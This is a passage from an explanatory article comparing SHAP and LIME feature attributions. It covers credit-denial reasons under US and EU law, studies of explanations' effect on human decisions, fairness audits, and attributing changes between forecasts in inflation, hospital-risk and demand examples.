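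Part of LIME's poor result may come from how the tools ranked features. Two of the three LIME versions ignored the sign of the coefficients, so they could name features that had helped the applicant. The two SHAP tools that also ignored signs did much worse than the four that used them, with 15% and 24% of similar applicants approved on the complex models. But signs cannot account for the whole gap, because no LIME version got below 20%, including the one that used signs, while the worst SHAP tool that used signs had 6%.

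The tools also disagreed about which features to name. On the complex models, two SHAP tools shared an average of 1.29 of their four drivers, and two LIME tools shared 0.31. After the researchers grouped features that described similar information, the averages rose to 1.80 and 1.51. Much of LIME's inconsistency therefore came from choosing different features from the same group. Applicants might not notice this if the lender uses the same phrase for every feature in a group.

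Changing even the four best drivers rarely got refused applicants approved. On the complex models, it brought at most 15% of them below the cut-off. Some applicants were far above the cut-off, and any four features usually have a limited effect in a model with hundreds.

Nobody knows the true main drivers in real credit data, so the study could only compare the tools with each other and with the benchmarks. The data provider also concealed some feature names, so the researchers could not test the translation into stated reasons. The tests measured whether a tool chose useful features, not whether its contributions added up, so they are not evidence that efficiency caused SHAP's better results.

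### What the law requires

The US requirement comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. The official interpretation of Regulation B requires the stated reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a principal reason, but it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it may choose its own method of selecting reasons. According to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), neither the statutes nor the regulation clearly defines a principal reason.

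The official interpretation gives two example methods. The lender can name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of either applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or all applicants. For a traditional scorecard that only adds up points, these differences are Shapley values, with the comparison group as the background data. The examples do not cover joint effects, on which attribution methods disagree.

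Regulation B therefore does not require contributions to sum to a particular total, and a lender could in principle use LIME. The lender would still have to show that the reasons were accurate, which would be difficult if they changed with the kernel width.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had made this point more explicitly in a 2022 circular, telling lenders that the duty to give accurate reasons also applied to complex algorithms and that they must validate explanation methods that only approximate the model. In May 2025, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including this circular. SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal was not necessarily final, because the bureau was still reviewing the documents. The withdrawal notice did not dispute the documents' legal analysis,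 according to the National Consumer Law Center's summary, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025).

According to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, from July 21, 2026 Regulation B no longer recognises disparate impact, which is discrimination through a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group. Shanklin and colleagues note that the new rule left the duty to give reasons in place.

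In the European Union, the leading judgment is Case C-203/22, which the Court of Justice decided on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

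That suggestion points away from dividing up a prediction and towards running the model again with different data.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on a high-risk AI system for a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness generally count as high-risk. A 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for them until December 2, 2027. It is less clear when people can first use Article 86, because it is in a different chapter from those duties but applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Like Regulation B, Article 86 does not mention feature contributions or require them to add up.

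In earlier editions of his book, Molnar suggested that the Shapley value might be the only legally compliant method where the law requires explanations, because it has a solid theory and distributes effects fairly. He added that he was not a lawyer and that this was only his intuition. The current version of *Shapley Values* omits the suggestion, and neither the US nor the EU rules support it.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

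Many lenders and other organisations use a model to advise a person who makes the final decision. An explanation might help that person notice when the model is wrong, but it might also make a wrong prediction more convincing. Only a test with people can show which effect is larger.

Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) tested explanations in *How Can I Choose an Explainer?* with professional fraud analysts, real transactions and a model already in use. The analysts reviewed some transactions with the data alone, some with the model's score as well, and some with the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for tree models. They were most accurate but slowest with the data alone. Adding the score made them less accurate, and adding an explanation recovered only part of the loss. The analysts liked LIME's explanations least, possibly because the explanations varied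 little from case to case.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' normal work. They found no evidence that any of the three methods improved decisions compared with the model's score alone. The partial benefit in the first study may therefore have depended on its design.

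*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (Hur et al., 2025) studied doctors who received a model's advice about ordering blood before surgery. The doctors followed the advice more closely when it came with a SHAP chart, and more closely still when the chart came with a clinical explanation in words. This shows that explanations can persuade, which is an advantage only if the advice is good. It also suggests that a chart of contributions is not enough by itself for professionals who are used to reasoning in other terms.

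These experiments do not isolate the effect of having contributions add up to the prediction's deviation from the average, because SHAP and LIME differ in many other ways, including how they choose features and how their charts look. A direct test would show people the same features in the same format and vary only whether the contributions added up.

### Checking whether groups are treated equally

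Auditors can also use explanations to compare how a model treats different groups of people. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) define *equal treatment* as having the same distribution of explanations for every group. To test a model for this, they calculate Shapley values for many people and train a second model, the inspector, to predict each person's group from those values alone. If the inspector does better than chance, the first model fails the test.

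The inspector can use Shapley values to detect differences between groups that a comparison of predictions would miss. Suppose a model adds two features. In one group, the first feature is usually high and the second low, and in the other group the reverse is true. The sums have the same distribution in both groups, so neither group gets higher predictions overall. But the Shapley values show that the first feature raises the predictions of one group and lowers those of the other.

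Checking only the contribution of the protected feature, such as sex, is not enough. With marginal averaging, that contribution is zero for any model that ignores the feature, even one that relies on proxies for it.

Mougan and colleagues mainly use Shapley values and discuss LIME as an alternative. The choice affects what passing their test implies. They prove that if the Shapley values have the same distribution in both groups, the predictions do too. The proof relies on efficiency, which means that the contributions add up to the prediction's deviation from the average, so the prediction cannot depend on the group if the contributions do not.

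LIME offers no such guarantee. Suppose a model's score is proportional to income, and one group earns much less than the other. With binning off, LIME's coefficient for income is a slope, which is the same for everyone apart from noise. The inspector cannot tell the groups apart from these coefficients, so the model passes even though its scores differ greatly between the groups. LIME's default bins would usually reveal the difference, because people with low and high incomes would get different coefficients.

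Whether the model in this example treats people unequally depends on what equal treatment means. It applies the same formula to everyone, and LIME's slopes correctly show this. The Shapley values differ because the groups' incomes differ. Ferrara (2026) writes in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that an inspector beating chance proves that the model treats groups differently. This claim is too strong if "treating differently" means applying different rules, because any model that uses a feature on which the groups differ could fail the test, even if the feature is legitimate.

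An auditor should also test the model's predictions directly, because a model built for the purpose can deceive both LIME and SHAP.

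## Explaining forecasts and changes between forecasts

Forecasters regularly explain why a forecast is above or below normal, and why it has changed since the last one. They usually do this with a table of drivers, and readers expect the contributions to add up to the difference being explained. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025), a review, gives the example of an inflation forecast two points above the historical mean. It recommends Shapley values partly because they divide the whole gap among the drivers.

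*Shapley Values* explains a random forest's forecast of one day's rentals for a bicycle rental scheme. The forecast is 4,945 rentals, about 420 above the average of 4,524, although the chapter describes it as below average. Temperature and humidity raise the forecast most, and a low rental count two days earlier lowers it most.

### Subtracting one explanation from another

If two sets of contributions each sum to a deviation from the same baseline, the baseline cancels when one set is subtracted from the other:

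$$\sum_i\bigl[\phi_i(x_2)-\phi_i(x_1)\bigr]=\bigl[f(x_2)-\bar f\,\bigr]-\bigl[f(x_1)-\bar f\,\bigr]=f(x_2)-f(x_1).$$

Suppose the day after the hot holiday with an event is also a hot holiday, but has no event. The demand forecast falls from 190 to 130. The table shows each feature's contribution to both forecasts.

| Method | Heat | Holiday | Event | Fourth input | Total | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
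| Shapley value | 40 → 20 | 30 → 10 | 20 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 90 → 30 | −60 |
| Equal-weight LIME, absent features as on an ordinary day | 35 → 20 | 25 → 10 | 15 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 75 → 30 | −45 |
| Equal-weight LIME, absent features switched to the other value | 35 → 35 | 25 → 25 | 15 → −15 | 0 → 0 | 75 → 45 | −30 |

The Shapley values account for the whole fall of 60. LIME accounts for 45 of it if absent features take their ordinary-day values, and for 30 under tabular LIME's own rule (last row).

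The part of a change that LIME leaves out is the difference between its shortfalls for the two forecasts. In the second row, the shortfall is 15 on the first day and zero on the second, so LIME leaves 15 units of the fall unexplained. If both shortfalls were large but equal, they would cancel, and LIME would account for the whole change even though it accounted for neither forecast in full.

Even the Shapley row may puzzle a reader, since heat's contribution drops by 20 although the second day is just as hot. The drop is heat's share of the lost joint effect. To find out which changed input moved the forecast, an analyst can use the first day as the reference for the second. This assigns the whole −60 to the event. The changes in the Shapley row also sum to −60, but they describe how the reasons for an above-normal forecast have changed.

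### A rise in trend inflation

Montes-Galdón (2026), in *Deep-π*, used Shapley values to divide movements in US trend inflation, the persistent part of inflation, among nine groups of monthly indicators. A neural network computes a target from the 122 indicators, and the trend moves 0.5% of the way towards it each month. The data run from February 1970 to December 2025. With only nine groups, the Shapley values can be calculated exactly from 512 coalitions a month. When a group is absent from a coalition, its indicators are set to their medians.

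The trend is a weighted average of the network's monthly outputs. Because Shapley values are additive, averaging the values for those outputs with the same weights gives each feature's contribution to the trend. Subtracting a feature's January 2019 contribution from a later one gives its contribution to the rise since then.

The table does this for the version of the trend that best forecasts inflation over the following year, up to its peak in March 2021. It compares a network design that uses only the current month's indicators with one that first averages them over recent months, giving more weight to months with similar conditions. "Other" combines three groups.

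| Contribution to the rise, percentage points | Current month only | Averaged over recent months |
|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 1.95 | 0.66 |
| Employment | 1.73 | 0.81 |
| Housing | −0.37 | −0.41 |
| Money and credit | 0.66 | 2.78 |
| Interest and exchange rates | 0.78 | 1.30 |
| Prices | 0.38 | −0.07 |
| Other | −0.17 | 0.53 |
| Change in baseline, and rounding | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| **Rise in the trend** | **4.91** | **5.56** |

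Both columns add up, but they divide the rise differently. Real activity and employment account for most of it in the first design, while money and credit account for half of it in the second. Much of the difference arises because money and credit surged for a few months in 2020, and the averaging design keeps that surge among its inputs for longer. When Montes-Galdón restricted that design to the current month's money and credit indicators, their contribution fell from 2.78 to 1.31. Neither design forecast inflation significantly better than the other after the pandemic, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either explanation. Montes-Galdón treats the disagreement as model uncertainty.

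The reference values mattered less. Replacing the medians with averages for 2010–2019 changed each group's contribution to the rise in the trends by at most 0.52 points.

Forecasters can also build a model whose parts add up to the forecast. Buckmann, Potjagailo and Schnattinger (2025), in *Blockwise Boosted Inflation*, modelled monthly UK inflation from 1989 to 2024 with more than 50 indicators, sorted into blocks such as global supply and domestic demand. Each block has its own decision trees, and the forecast is the 2% inflation target plus the blocks' outputs. The model has no joint effects between blocks, so it needs no rule for dividing them, and Shapley values are used only within blocks. Removing this block structure did not improve the forecasts, and the model's typical errors were 10–25% smaller than those of a simple autoregression, which forecasts inflation from its own past values.

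The additive design still leaves some arbitrary choices. When indicators in different blocks carry similar information, which block gets the credit depends on the training process. Buckmann and colleagues normally shuffle the blocks' training order, and found that blocks trained earlier tended to get a larger share of the credit, though supply remained the main driver of the recent surge.

### Changes in a patient's risk

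A predicted sepsis risk of 40% suggests that a patient is improving if the prediction was 70% an hour ago, but getting worse if it was 10%. In *DeltaSHAP*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) therefore divide changes in predicted risk among the patient's newest measurements. They tested the method on a neural network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will deteriorate within 24 hours, using about 41,000 stays at one US hospital and 2.5 million predictions.

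DeltaSHAP compares the prediction that includes the newest measurements with the prediction that uses the last known values in their place. It adds the new measurements in 25 random orders, averages each measurement's effect, and rescales these averages to sum to the total change in the prediction. If every measurement uses the same 25 orders, the rescaling changes nothing, because the effects in each order already sum to the total change.

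The total is the effect of the new measurements. It can differ from the change since the last displayed score because the model uses a fixed window of recent hours, so each update also drops the oldest hour. A theorem in *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) covers the full change. For an additive and efficient method with a fixed baseline, the change in a prediction equals the contributions of the newest readings, plus the changes in the contributions of readings that stay in the window, minus the earlier contributions of readings that have left it.

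A sales forecast illustrates the three parts of a change between forecasts. Suppose the forecast is 0.6 times the latest day's sales plus 0.4 times the previous day's, and normal sales are 100. Sales are 120 on Monday, 110 on Tuesday and 130 on Wednesday. The forecast made after Tuesday is 114, which is 14 above normal, with Monday contributing 8 and Tuesday 6. The forecast made after Wednesday is 122, with Tuesday contributing 4 and Wednesday 18. The forecast rises by 8 because Wednesday's sales add 18, the lower weight on Tuesday subtracts 2, and dropping Monday subtracts 8. If Wednesday's sales had been normal, the forecast would have fallen by 10 even though no day's sales were below normal.

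To compare DeltaSHAP with other methods, its developers removed up to a quarter of each patient's newest measurements, starting with those a method ranked highest, and tracked how far the prediction moved. DeltaSHAP scored 22.6, LIME 8.2 and GradSHAP 6.2, where higher is better. GradSHAP estimates contributions from the model's slopes. The test favours DeltaSHAP because it removes only the kind of measurement DeltaSHAP is designed to rank. In the *Delta-XAI* experiments, which removed the 50 readings each method ranked highest, GradSHAP scored 9.1 and LIME 1.7 on a similar measure. Whether LIME scores higher than GradSHAP therefore depends on the test. Both tests measure rankings, so they do not show whether contributions that add up are more useful to doctors.

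### When the baseline moves

Many forecasters use a recent average, such as the past year's, as the baseline and update it regularly. When the baseline changes between two forecasts, the changes in the features' contributions sum to the change in the forecast minus the change in the baseline.

Suppose the reference days for the demand forecast are all ordinary at first, but by the next day 30% of them are hot. The average prediction rises from 100 to 106.

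| | Heat | Holiday | Event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day, old baseline | 40 | 30 | 20 | 90 |
| First day, new baseline | 28 | 33 | 23 | 84 |
| Second day, new baseline | 14 | 10 | 0 | 24 |

Subtracting the first row from the last gives −66, although the forecast fell by 60. The difference of 6 is the rise in the baseline. An analyst can report this rise on a separate line, but heat's change of −26 would still include the effect of comparing the last day with hotter days. Recalculating the first day against the new baseline avoids this and gives changes of −14, −23 and −23, which sum to −60. These differ from the earlier −20, −20 and −20 because both days are now compared with hotter days.

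*Explaining the "Why"* (2026) allows the reference to come from normal periods or from a model of trend and season instead of a plain average, so a forecaster can compare a July day with a typical July day. *ShapShift* (2026) explains why the average itself moved by dividing a shift in the mean prediction among changes in the make-up of the data, such as a change in the share of employed people who have low incomes.

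### When the model changes

If the model is retrained between forecasts, the lines can be misleading even when their total is correct. Suppose the engineers retrain the demand model overnight, which raises the holiday's separate effect from 10 to 20 and the joint effect from 60 to 80. The second day's forecast is 140 instead of 130, and its contributions are 20 for heat and 20 for the holiday. Subtracting the first day's contributions gives −20 for heat, −10 for the holiday and −20 for the event. These sum to the actual fall of 50, because an ordinary day's forecast is still 100. But the holiday's −10 combines a loss of 20 from the cancelled event with a gain of 10 from the new model, and no line shows the effect of retraining separately.

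*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) treats the model version as one more input. The paper is about banks' forecasts of credit losses, which can change because of new loans, a new economic scenario, a revised model or a manager's adjustment. Analysts commonly replace one of these at a time and record how much the forecast changes at each step, so each one's share depends on the order. In the demand example, cancelling the event first gives −60 for the event and +10 for the model. Updating the model first gives +30 for the model and −80 for the event. The Shapley division averages the two orders, giving −70 for the event and +20 for the model.

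Dividing a change exactly among five changed inputs takes 30 runs besides the two forecasts already made. Each run must also be possible and make sense. If the new model needs a column that the old data lack, Mei and Lin advise combining the model and the data into one line. Their paper describes the method but does not apply it to real forecasts.

Consistency applies only when a feature's marginal contributions all move in the same direction or stay the same. Retraining usually raises some and lowers others. The review of economic time series is therefore too optimistic about most retraining when it suggests that consistency allows reliable comparisons between a first-quarter and a second-quarter model.

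Retraining can also revise explanations of the past. Montes-Galdón re-estimated the inflation model every month from December 2020 to November 2023. In those monthly estimates, the rise in the forward-looking trend came mainly from employment and from money and credit. When the version that uses only current indicators is estimated on the full sample, real activity contributes most.

### Past values as inputs

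Forecasting models often use many past values of the same series, which tend to be strongly correlated. Suppose demand was 20 units above average both yesterday and the day before. One model multiplies yesterday's excess by 0.5, and the retrained model multiplies each day's excess by 0.25. Both add 10 units to the forecast. The contributions of the two days are 10 and 0 in the first model and 5 and 5 in the second. A table of changes would therefore show that yesterday's demand had become less important. Treating the recent history as a single feature gives a contribution of 10 for both models.

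*DynSurvX* (2026), which explains survival predictions for patients, follows this approach. It first calculates one Shapley value for a patient's whole history of a measurement, then divides the history into time intervals to show when the measurement mattered. Grouping also reduces the number of impossible histories the model has to process, such as a very high temperature in the middle of an otherwise average series. *DynSHAP* (2026) instead fills in absent readings with values predicted from those present, which produces more realistic histories but has the problems of conditional averaging.

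The contribution of a past value also doesn't explain what caused that value. In the bicycle example, rain may have caused the low count two days earlier. In that case, the forecast is lower partly because of the rain, but the chart shows this effect as the count's contribution.

### Explaining the forecast or the event

Contributions divide up the model's forecast, so they cannot explain its error. Suppose the original model forecasts demand of 130 for the second day and actual demand is 150, which is 50 above normal. The contributions explain 30 of that 50. The other 20 is forecast error and can't be assigned to any feature. In early 2021, Montes-Galdón's forward-looking model predicted inflation of close to 4% over the next year, but actual inflation was 7.3%. Even an exact division of that forecast can't explain the gap of about three percentage points.

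An accurate forecast does not prove that its drivers are correctly identified either, as the two network designs showed. Montes-Galdón describes the contributions as statistical and notes that employment, for example, reflects both labour supply and labour demand. Buckmann and colleagues come closer to a causal reading by requiring some relationships to have the direction that economic theory predicts, but they still call their model predictive rather than fully structural.

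### What to publish with the contributions

A forecaster can present the change in the retrained demand model as a short reconciliation.

| | Units |
|---|---|
| Previous forecast | 190 |
| Event cancelled | −70 |
| Model update | +20 |
| **New forecast** | **140** |

Readers also need some information that the table does not contain:

- the baseline, the period or cases it comes from, and whether it has changed since the last forecast
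- the model version, and how the analyst grouped the inputs and filled in absent ones
- the sampling error of each contribution, if the software did not use every coalition
- the results from another model of similar accuracy, if they differ
- the forecast's own margin of error and, once the outcome is known, the actual error.

Mei and Lin also recommend keeping the random seed, the sampled orders and the settings of every mixed run, so that others can reproduce the figures. A forecaster who uses LIME must add a line for the unexplained remainder, which would be 15 of the 60 units in the first example.
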